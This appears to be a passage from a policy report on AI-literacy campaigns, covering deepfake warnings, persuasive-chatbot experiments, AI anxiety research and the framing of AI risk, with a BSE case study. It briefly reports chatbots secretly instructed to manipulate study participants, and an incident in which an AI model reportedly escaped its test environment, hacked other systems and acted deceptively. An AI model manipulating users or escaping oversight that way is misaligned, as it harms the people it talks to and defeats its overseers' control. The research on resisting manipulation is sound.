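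That is a large effect by the standards of public campaigns, but it covers only belief in false items. The warning that left discernment unchanged in the 70% and 40% example would also have counted as a success by this measure. The effects of labels varied widely with wording, design and timing, and Valenzuela and Herasimenka warn that a badly made label can do nothing or even backfire.

The IPIE review also suggests that many campaigns warn about the wrong kind of AI content. In recent studies, people have become more sceptical of fake images and videos but often find false AI-written text more credible than true information. A campaign about deepfake videos may therefore increase people's existing suspicion of video without changing how much they trust text.

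### Warnings about persuasive chatbots

A chatbot can mislead people without stating anything false, by presenting only the arguments for one side. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether a short warning protects people against this. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, participants answered a political question, talked to a chatbot secretly instructed to change their opinion, and then answered again. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 to discuss one of 15 political questions.

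Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. These participants changed their opinions 48.1% less than those who did not read the warning (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this gave no clear extra protection, so the general warning seems to have been enough.

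The warning reduced the change in opinion by only 2.06 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.73 to 3.40). One reason this looks so much smaller is that, even without a warning, the chatbots shifted opinions by an average of only 8.42 points.

That doesn't explain the whole difference, since 48.1% of 8.42 is about four points, not two. The rest probably comes from how the averages were weighted. Suppose a chatbot moves opinions by 4 points on one topic and 12 on another, and a warning halves both shifts, preventing 2 points of change on the first and 6 on the second. If the first topic counts nine times as much because it has far more participants, the average reduction is 2.4 points. That is only 30% of the simple average shift of 8 points, even though the warning prevented half the change on each topic. In the real data, the larger housing experiment found a reduction of 1.81 points, while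 the smaller one found more than three.

The percentage better shows how well the warning worked against the persuasion people met, and the points show how much difference it made to their views. Neither figure is exact, because the chatbot usually argued against a person's starting position. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time even without any persuasion, and a warning can't prevent that, so some of the 8.42 points may not be persuasion. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still sound, because the warning was assigned at random.

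Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points more among warned participants, a difference that could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was reasonably targeted. But the interval around that estimate extends to a loss of 2.35 points, so the warning may have reduced trust by as much as the 2.06 points of opinion change it prevented.

A bigger gap is that the experiments could not measure discernment, because they used political questions on which reasonable people disagree and every chatbot had instructions to persuade. Other researchers have used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories with factual arguments. If the warning also halved the effect of those conversations, it would make people less responsive to good evidence as well as to manipulation. Orchinik and Rand say future work should test this.

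Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a longer lesson that resembles a unit in a mass-enrolment course. People played the part of a chatbot in training by predicting the next word in a sentence, imitating model answers and choosing which of two responses would earn a higher reward. The lesson also showed how chatbots use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

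The 274 participants then each talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money out of them by any means, and the third helped them book a hotel but favoured certain "featured" ones. Those who had taken the lesson had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted. If half the control group had given in, 37% of those who took the lesson would have done so. The interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the lesson could have had hardly any effect.

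Persuasion fell in all three cases, including the charity appeal, which looks more like general resistance than better judgement. But among those who paid, people who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity than the control group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the swindler ($43.18 against $60.82). That would show better judgement if it held up, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused, and few people remain in each group. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the lesson and after the history video, perhaps because both covered AI's limitations.

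### How warnings help people dismiss real recordings

The more people know about deepfakes, the easier it becomes to deny a genuine recording. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* calls this the "liar's dividend". Suppose a recording shows a minister taking a bribe, and she says it is fake. Voters learn very little from her denial, because she would say the same whether or not she was guilty, so they have to rely on how common they think such fakes are. If they think 2 in every 100 recordings of this kind are fake, they will be 98% sure that she took the bribe. If a campaign convinces them that 30 in 100 are fake, they will be only 70% sure, so the minister benefits from the campaign even if nobody has ever made a deepfake of her.

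Ternovski and colleagues describe two real cases from 2021. Some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that the video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake, although Trump had posted it himself. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off the squad. Video experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

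In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 adults in the Netherlands a genuine video of the European politician Frans Timmermans speaking about climate policy. Some then read an invented fact-check that called the video a deepfake made by the climate lobby, and others read one that said only that it contained inaccurate claims. Both fact-checks made the video seem less credible, and the effect was still present three days later.

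People found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, yet it did about as much damage. A denial apparently doesn't have to convince people to raise doubts. Support for the climate policies themselves did not change, however. A politician who falsely calls a recording a deepfake might therefore make voters doubt it without changing their other views, though if the recording showed a bribe, that doubt would be enough to protect the politician.

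In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, wrongly flagging the real confession as a deepfake similarly lowered the guilt rating, from 2.18 to 1.29. In their third, which used a video of a vegan influencer admitting to eating meat, viewers of the real video mostly did not believe the false label, and its effect on their verdict could have been due to chance. Viewers can sometimes resist a false label, but the experiments don't show when.

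None of these studies compared a country before and after a campaign about deepfakes, so nobody knows how much campaigns add to the liar's dividend. People would learn about deepfakes anyway from news coverage and their own experience with AI tools. Telling people only "don't believe everything you see" doesn't help them recognise what is real. A campaign can limit its contribution by also explaining how to confirm that something is real, for example by looking for the full recording or for reports from several news organisations.

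### From an experiment to a national campaign

In nearly all these experiments, people read or watched the warning seconds or minutes before they needed it. The researchers also paid them for their attention and usually excluded those who were inattentive. Orchinik and Rand, for example, removed 312 of their first 2,361 recruits because they failed attention checks or seemed to be bots. Participants didn't see an advertisement for an AI company between the warning and the conversation.

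A campaign would lose much of this effect. Suppose 40% of adults see the message and take it in, as in the earlier example about family passwords. Suppose also that half the effect has faded by the time they meet a manipulative chatbot. The reduction of 2.06 points would then shrink to about 0.4 points averaged across all adults, and any general distrust would shrink too. The American results that vanished within a week suggest that a single message may do little lasting good or harm, though the effect of the Dutch accusation, which concerned one particular video, lasted at least three days. Repeating the message could preserve both the benefit and the distrust.

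A warning about persuasion would work better inside the chatbot, where people would see it at the right moment. Regulators could require the large AI companies to include one. But someone who builds a chatbot to manipulate voters would leave the warning out, so there is still some reason to teach people in advance.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs launched a public education campaign before the 2025 general election, according to a parliamentary reply from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026). The campaign highlighted how foreign influence operations had used deepfake videos and AI-generated posts against other countries. The National Library Board also teaches people to check sources through a programme called S.U.R.E. (Source, Understand, Research, Evaluate).

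MDDI presents the campaign as one safeguard among several. Singapore's election laws ban deepfakes that misrepresent candidates, and the government can issue corrections to AI-generated falsehoods or have harmful content blocked. These powers give Singapore's campaign an advantage over one that can only advise, because an official correction identifies which item is false. But voters who distrust the government may not believe its correction of a video that embarrasses a minister.

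MDDI cites no evaluation of the campaign, so its effect on voters is unknown. Even an election with few deepfakes would be weak evidence that the campaign worked, because the legal ban could have kept them away on its own. The campaign may have spread distrust, since its stories about deepfakes in foreign elections resemble the alarming messages that made Americans doubt a real clip of Romney. Singaporeans might have reacted differently, especially if the campaign also told them where to check suspicious content.

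Singapore's government could have tested this at little cost by showing its online advertisements to a random half of users and asking both halves to judge a mix of real and fake clips. A survey like Canada's, which only measured whether people felt able to spot disinformation, would not have detected any rise in distrust. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in belief in real videos from 70% to 67%, Singapore would have needed about 3,800 people in each half if everyone judged one clip, and fewer if they judged several.

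## Whether information reduces anxiety about AI

Many people hope that explaining AI to the public will also reduce anxiety about it. The sponsors of the US Senate bill, for instance, want one campaign to raise both awareness of AI and trust in it. AI anxiety, which is distress or unease, is different from concern, which is the judgement that AI is risky. A safety engineer may expect a serious accident without feeling anxious, while an office worker who sees no danger to anyone may dread having to use a chatbot in front of her colleagues.

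### Measuring anxiety and concern

Researchers usually measure AI anxiety with the AI Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang published in 2019. People rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 21 to 147. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, describes the scale's four parts.

| Part of the scale | Statements | Subject |
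|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning about AI and using it |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI taking over people's work |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Risks that AI poses to society |
| AI configuration | 3 | Contact with human-like AI systems |

The scale doesn't cleanly separate feelings from judgements. *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* quotes one statement from each of the scale's first two parts. The first, "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious", describes a feeling. The second, "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job", could too, but an economist who calmly expects job losses might also agree with it. A single total would also hide differences like the one in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), where 109 pupils averaged 3.09 on learning anxiety, below the midpoint of 4, but 4.46 on the fear that AI might make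 people "even lazier".

Anxiety about AI overlaps with negative opinion of it, but the two are distinct. Among 335 trainee teachers in *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, anxiety and negative attitudes had a correlation of 0.67, so they shared a little under half of their variation. Anxiety had no relation to positive attitudes (r = −0.01), so anxious trainees saw as much good in AI as calm ones did.

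Opinion polls mostly measure concern. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll released in October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. People can think AI is developing too quickly without being distressed about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, found 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of the 38% may well be distressed, but the question doesn't show how many.

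Of the recent polls, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring anxiety, because it asked people in 32 countries whether AI makes them "nervous" or "excited". The two answers were almost equally common, and many people gave both. Europeans and North Americans were more likely than others to be nervous, while people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited. Even this poll doesn't distinguish passing unease from worry serious enough to disrupt sleep.

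### The case for calming people with information

The argument that a campaign will reduce anxiety has three premises:

1. People are anxious about AI because they do not understand it.
2. Campaigns raise understanding.
3. When people understand AI better, they become less anxious.

The second premise, that campaigns can inform people, holds in a modest form, since a campaign can probably teach a simple fact to a few more people in every hundred. The first premise, that ignorance causes the anxiety, is easy to confuse with the third, that information relieves it, but either can be true without the other. A fear that began in ignorance may survive a good explanation, as it does for many nervous flyers, and a lesson might soothe someone whose anxiety had nothing to do with ignorance.

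Recent American polls cast some doubt on the premise that familiarity with AI reduces anxiety about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024, with about one adult in four using one daily. Yet more people expected AI to harm them than to benefit them, and younger adults were deeply sceptical too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released earlier, in March, also found that use was rising while opinions soured. But people can use a chatbot without understanding it. AI also became more powerful over those years, which may have given people more to worry about even if familiarity calmed them a little.

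More information about AI, at least of the kind found in newspapers, did not make the Swiss public more comfortable with it. In a survey by Baumann and colleagues, the share of people who wanted humans alone to make the decisions it asked about rose from 18% to 26% as news about AI multiplied after ChatGPT's launch.

### Knowledge and attitudes

Science communication researchers use the term "deficit model" for the idea that people distrust a technology because they know little about it. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues tested this idea with a meta-analysis of almost 200 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts did have more favourable attitudes to science, but the correlation was only about 0.08. It varied little between cultures and more between technologies, so the average is an unreliable guide to any one technology. The surveys were also too early to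 cover chatbots.

A person's general outlook seems to matter more than information. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories to a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The best predictor of a favourable answer was optimism about science and technology in general. Education and access to information also helped predict answers, but their role varied by country. A campaign that explains neural networks does little to change that general outlook.

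In the most detailed work on knowledge of AI, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. Few people expect this result. Tully, Longoni and Appel first asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose customers who knew more about AI.

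Tully and colleagues tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions instead of self-ratings. Among 1,006 American adults, the preference for having an AI rather than a human do tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story was 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale for each additional correct answer out of 25. In another study of 234 students, those who scored lower were more willing to let a chatbot write their assignments. The researchers found the same pattern across 27 countries, but there they measured literacy partly by counting AI-related job titles and programming activity, which are poor measures of what ordinary citizens know.

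Their explanation is that people who don't know how AI works see it as magical. When a program tells a joke, they assume it must have something like a sense of humour, and they feel awe. People who know that the program matches patterns in data are less impressed. The explanation predicts that the effect will disappear for tasks that need no human qualities. In a further experiment, the effect reversed for such tasks, with more knowledgeable people preferring AI.

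Tully and colleagues measured fear of AI in a study of 1,000 people, using statements such as "I fear that artificial intelligence will turn against humans". People who knew less about AI were more afraid of it and thought it less capable, but were still more willing to use it. If teaching had the effect these correlations suggest, a course would leave people less afraid of AI but also less keen to use it. *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, the researchers' summary for marketers, warns that education may dampen adoption. A ministry that tried to increase AI use by educating people out of their fears might therefore reduce it.

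The link with fear was also weak. Each extra correct answer out of 17 was associated with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale. Even if knowledge caused the whole difference, a course that taught people five more answers would reduce fear by less than half a point, and an advertisement that taught them one would reduce it by less than a tenth of a point.

### Correlations between literacy and anxiety

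Studies of students usually find a stronger link. The table shows the correlations from *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* (1,482 people), *Artificial intelligence literacy, rather than artificial intelligence anxiety* (physiotherapy students) and the study of trainee teachers. The last row uses the results of Tully and colleagues. The percentages express each correlation as a share of people, assuming that both scores follow a bell curve.

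| Group | Correlation | More anxious than average, among the less literate half | More anxious than average, among the more literate half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing students | −0.43 | 64% | 36% |
| Physiotherapy students | −0.25 | 58% | 42% |
| Trainee teachers | −0.18 | 56% | 44% |
| Online participants, with tested knowledge | −0.11 | 54% | 46% |

The differences may be partly due to how researchers measured literacy. On most AI literacy scales, people rate their own skills, and someone anxious about learning AI will probably rate hers low, whatever she knows. The correlation between literacy and anxiety then partly reflects confidence. In the nursing study, self-efficacy with AI was closely related to both literacy and anxiety. Comparing only students with equal self-efficacy would reduce the correlation from −0.43 to about −0.28.

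None of these figures shows that teaching reduces anxiety. *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* found that students who had taken an AI course were less likely to be in the most anxious group. The course may have calmed them, or the most anxious students may have avoided it. By contrast, *Dynamic pathways in the development of university students' AI literacy* proposes that anxious students pay more attention to AI's risks and limits and so learn more about it. If that happens often, surveys will understate any calming effect of knowledge.

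### What happens when people are taught

Only an experiment can settle the third premise, and very few exist. In *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course*, 34 trainee teachers filled in an anxiety questionnaire before and after a course in which they used AI. Their average score barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.74, and their anxiety about learning AI and about losing jobs to it both stayed about the same.

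The sample was so small that the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.33 points to a rise of 0.44. A fall of 0.33 would be about a quarter of a standard deviation, a larger effect than the average health campaign has on knowledge. The study also had no comparison group, so other events during the term could have masked an effect. It therefore doesn't support the third premise, but it doesn't disprove it either.

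A randomised trial with surgery patients had more encouraging results, but it measured anxiety about surgery, not about AI. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, Gökmen and Demir Gökmen compared a short, structured conversation about AI-related information with a supportive conversation of the same length. Patients who had the first were less anxious just before their operation and felt more in control. However, patients knew which conversation they had had, and the researchers think the effect is probably inflated. A national campaign also can't provide each person with a conversation just before they are likely to feel anxious.

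Providers of mass-enrolment courses could run a much better test almost for free. They could let a random half of registrants start at once and the other half two months later, then measure anxiety in both groups just before the second group starts. With about 390 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They should report the parts of the anxiety scale separately, because a course might make people less nervous about learning AI but more worried about their jobs, leaving the total unchanged.

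### Fear messages and workable responses

Some campaigns set out to frighten people, as Tips From Former Smokers did. The best-known theory of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, people first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they decide it isn't, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they judge whether the recommended response works and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both act against the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or dismissing the message as scaremongering.

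In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, from studies of fear messages. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. The effect was about twice as large (0.43 against 0.21) when the messages included a statement that people could carry out the advice or that it would work. The messages also worked better for one-off acts than for repeated ones, as Wakefield and colleagues would expect.

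The findings support only half of the theory. Fear messages were more effective when they included a workable response, but those without one still helped a little, and the researchers found no conditions in which fear messages backfired. That may be because people often already know the remedy, as smokers know they could quit. But many people would have no idea what to do about a new danger from AI.

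The meta-analysis also didn't examine whether people remained anxious afterwards. Suppose 20 million adults see a frightening advertisement about imitated voices, and 4% of them agree on a family password as a result. That protects 800,000 people, but the other 19.2 million have heard about the danger and done nothing new. If many of them become slightly more uneasy about the telephone, the campaign has worked and has also raised anxiety.

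Campaigns are unlikely to make people feel much more capable, since health campaigns have hardly changed self-efficacy (r = 0.02). It is safer to recommend something that nearly everyone already believes they can do, such as hanging up a telephone.

### Voice-clone scams and job loss

This makes some worries about AI much better subjects for a campaign than others.

| | Voice-clone scam | Losing a job to AI |
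|---|---|---|
| What one person can do | Hang up and call back on a known number | Retrain, save money or look for other work |
| Whether it works | Almost always, if the number is right | Uncertain, and it may take years to find out |
| Who else has to act | Hardly anyone, though banks can help | Employers, unions and governments |

An advertisement about a scam can describe both the threat and the remedy in one sentence. Someone who follows the advice has less reason to be anxious because she is less likely to be scammed.

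Job loss is a far more widespread worry. The title of Lippert (2026), *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, states the result of a Pew survey of 37 countries. In Quinnipiac's March poll, seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who can picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the motorway he drives. A course on writing prompts would not stop his employer from buying those trucks.

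"Learn AI or be left behind" is therefore a risky slogan. It makes the threat vivid but offers a response that nobody has shown to work for most people who hear it. The theory predicts that some of them will stop listening, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI. A campaign could do better by directing people to specific help, such as a retraining grant, advice on their rights when an employer introduces AI, or a public consultation on new rules. That help has to exist first, just as cervical screening campaigns needed a screening service. About eight in ten Americans want the government to make protecting workers a high priority, so many of them already seem to think they can't deal with this threat alone.

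### Whether calm is a proper aim

Distress about AI does harm whether or not the danger is real. Losing sleep over a job doesn't make it more secure, and a person too nervous to open a chatbot can't learn from experience what it gets wrong. Anxiety about learning to use AI is especially worth addressing, because a patient tutor can reduce it without taking a position on how dangerous AI is.

Calming people about AI's consequences is harder to defend. If the concern is justified, reassurance misleads them and removes pressure on those who could reduce the risk. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of the companies developing the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one because he fears China would gain an advantage. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful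 AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A government that disagrees can argue its case, but presenting that case as a literacy course is political advocacy. A government that wants businesses to adopt AI quickly has a motive to do this.

Defenders of reassurance can rightly reply that some fears are plainly exaggerated and that leaving them alone is no more neutral than correcting them. But a campaign that corrects them for this reason is aiming for accuracy, and calm is a by-product. The same standard would oblige it to alarm people who are too relaxed. A good surgeon meets this standard by explaining what will happen and what the patient can do, without claiming that the operation is safer than it is.

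Organisers can ask about beliefs and feelings separately to find out whether a course calmed people by changing their view of the risk or by helping them cope with it. Suppose that before a course, 40% of participants think they will probably lose their job to AI, and 20% often lose sleep over it. If afterwards 40% still expect to lose their job but only 10% lose sleep, the course has helped people live with the risk. If instead only 20% still expect to lose their job, participants may also sleep better, but the course has helped those who changed their minds only if they had overestimated the risk.

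## Whether a campaign would correct or entrench misperceptions of AI risk

A belief about AI risk can be a misperception because someone is too certain of it, even if it later turns out to be true. This matters because experts disagree widely on some of the biggest questions. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 99%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). A campaign can't responsibly call either estimate wrong, but it can correct someone who believes all experts agree with one of them.

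Most researchers fall in between. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

Critics dispute even these numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some distrust the survey partly because its organisers have links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had also written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction.

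### Four kinds of claim

Before a campaign corrects anyone, its writers need to know what kind of claim they are making.

| Kind of claim | Example | What an official campaign can say |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | A chatbot can state a falsehood fluently | The fact, plainly |
| Fact that changes within months | AI fails at most research-level mathematics | The fact with its date, and where to find the latest |
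| Contested forecast | AI will probably cause human extinction | The range of expert estimates and the main reasons for them |
| Judgement of value | Faster medical research is worth some risk of disaster | What the choice is, and how citizens can influence it |

Misperceptions about settled facts are the easiest to correct. Wood and Porter's experiments showed that people usually move towards the truth when given a factual correction. The existence of a dispute can also be a settled fact. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A campaign can therefore say that serious experts worry about extinction without saying whether they are right.

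Beliefs about AI's future are harder to correct because experts disagree about it. A government leaflet that listed loss of human control over AI as a "myth" would be taking one side of a scientific dispute. A different leaflet could still correct readers who think that loss of control is certain or that no expert takes it seriously.

Better evidence can't settle a value judgement. Two people may put the chance of an AI disaster at 5% and still disagree about whether to slow development, because one of them has a sick child who might benefit from faster medical research.

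Short slogans often combine several kinds of claim. "AI is safe" includes a factual claim about how systems have performed in tests, a forecast of how they will behave outside tests, and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The people running a campaign can usually vouch only for the factual claim.

### Content that goes out of date

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI models. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The claim that AI fails at nearly all research-level mathematics was true when Tier 4 launched but had become false 14 months later.

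Suppose a government course containing that sentence opened in January 2026, and the sentence became false that September. If equal numbers of people took the course each month for two years, two-thirds would learn the claim after it had become false. The other third would learn it while it was true, but nobody would tell them when it changed, so by the end of 2027 everyone who remembered the lesson would be wrong.

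A course that wrongly says AI is bad at mathematics can also distort people's view of AI risk. Someone who has learned from an official source that AI can't do advanced reasoning has a reason to dismiss any warning that assumes it can. A statement that AI is bad at something may also be the most reassuring part of a course, and so the part people most want to keep believing.

It is unclear how many people would hold on to the outdated belief. People who use AI every day will see it improve, but those who rarely use it, whom literacy programmes most want to reach, have fewer chances to notice. Courses are more likely than advertisements to leave people with outdated beliefs, because they can stay online long after their writers have stopped updating them.

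### The sponsor's interests

A sponsor can mislead people by choosing which true things to mention. The British government wants more workers to use AI, and its most prominent beginners' courses come from companies that sell AI. A lesson on writing better prompts may be entirely accurate but never cover whether to use the tool at all.

If an AI company's course makes learners trust the company more, it might also make them less keen on regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support regulating AI, while people who trusted the government more were more likely to support it. But the survey can't show that trusting companies reduces support for regulation, since people who already dislike regulation may trust companies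 for that reason.

Advocacy groups that warn about AI have interests too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger AI policy. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw four messages at a time and chose which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last. This fits a 2026 poll of American voters, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

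A test like this identifies the message that persuades people, which may not be the one that informs them. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so news of a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are. They nevertheless recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", to raise AI's political importance. That may be a reasonable strategy for a pressure group, but in a literacy campaign it would create a misperception.

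Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) shows the same selection at work. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence they hear. Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans in late July 2026, changed the script, and ran more in August. The first script said AI was "making people dumber", which did badly because users didn't think it was happening to them. The second said AI was "dehumanizing", which scored much better. The scores measured how listeners felt about each line, so a line could score better without being more accurate.

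The more important change concerned catastrophe. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced them with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures, and other parts of the script had also changed.

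This finding qualifies the Seismic Foundation's, since people apparently find catastrophic risk easier to believe in when it is presented with a real event. A campaign could describe the incident as a fact. But the claim that "AI may destroy humanity" is a forecast that needs further argument, and a horrified listener may not notice that the speaker has moved from one to the other.

Participants also heard a script in favour of rapid AI development and rejected many of its claims, including that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. So people resist some persuasion, and knowing who is behind a message probably helps them do so. A claim can still be true when its source has an interest in it, whether it is an AI company's warning or a safety group's statistics.

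Either side can pay to repeat its message. Trippenbach and colleagues point to several Super PACs (American political spending groups) that aim to elect legislators inclined to avoid AI regulation. Message tests can't show how this kind of paid advertising affects public beliefs, because they measure how people who have agreed to listen react to a single message.

### False certainty and British beef

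The clearest example of a government entrenching a misperception of risk is Britain's response to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s. Scientists initially thought BSE would behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that was not known to harm people. If they were right, beef was safe to eat.

Officials knew they might be wrong about the risk BSE posed to people. In early 1988 a senior official at the agriculture ministry told colleagues that there was no evidence people could catch the disease, but added, "we cannot say there is no risk". The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes the remark from evidence to the official inquiry. The government took precautions in case BSE could spread to people.

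Ministers and officials repeatedly told the public that beef was safe to eat. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) found that some of these statements didn't mention that this depended on the food industry properly following the precautions. People therefore took them to mean that BSE could not pass to humans at all. As evidence built up against the comparison with scrapie, a sheep disease not known to infect humans, the government didn't conceal the research, but it never told the public that transmission to humans now looked more likely.

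On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The inquiry concluded that the earlier impression of safety contributed significantly to the public's feeling of betrayal. It did not measure trust before and after the announcement, so the size of the loss of trust is unknown.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*, the inquiry found that ministers and civil servants had wanted to prevent panic and protect beef exports, and it described their approach as "sedation". It did not accuse the government of deliberately lying. *BSE in the UK*, an academic analysis, says that official messages did not address the uncertainty at all, apparently because the government feared the public would overreact. The government's own interests and the false certainty of its messages thus reinforced each other.

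Governments could easily leave out a condition in the same way when they talk about AI. "This chatbot is suitable for children" may be true only while its filters work, and "AI models are safe to release" may depend on tests that nobody has yet run on the next model. If the campaign leaves out the condition, people will not know what to watch for, and they will feel deceived if the safeguard fails.

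A government that reassures people often enough will almost certainly be wrong at some point. Suppose it dismisses ten AI dangers, each with an independent 10% chance of proving real. The chance that at least one reassurance fails is 65%. The public would probably remember a failure, even though each reassurance had a 90% chance of being right.

Warnings stated with certainty have the same weakness. If a campaign declares that AI will eliminate half of all office jobs by 2028 and it doesn't, people may ignore the next warning, even if it is correct. The BSE case is evidence only about reassurance, however, and it differs from some AI risks because cases of human disease eventually proved the reassurances wrong. A forecast of human extinction can't be confirmed in time for anyone to learn from it, so mistaken reassurance about extinction could last much longer.

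### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

Some critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public debates such risks, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. If the critics are right, a campaign about extinction could correct misperceptions of that risk but lead people to underestimate present harms.

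*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks. The table shows how the headlines about the threat to humanity changed ratings compared with the control group.

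| What people rated | Scale | First experiment to measure it | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens | 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |

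An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one step while the rest stay put. "Uncertain" means that chance could explain the result after the researchers allowed for the many hypotheses they were testing. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42, which did not recur in the larger third experiment. People still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

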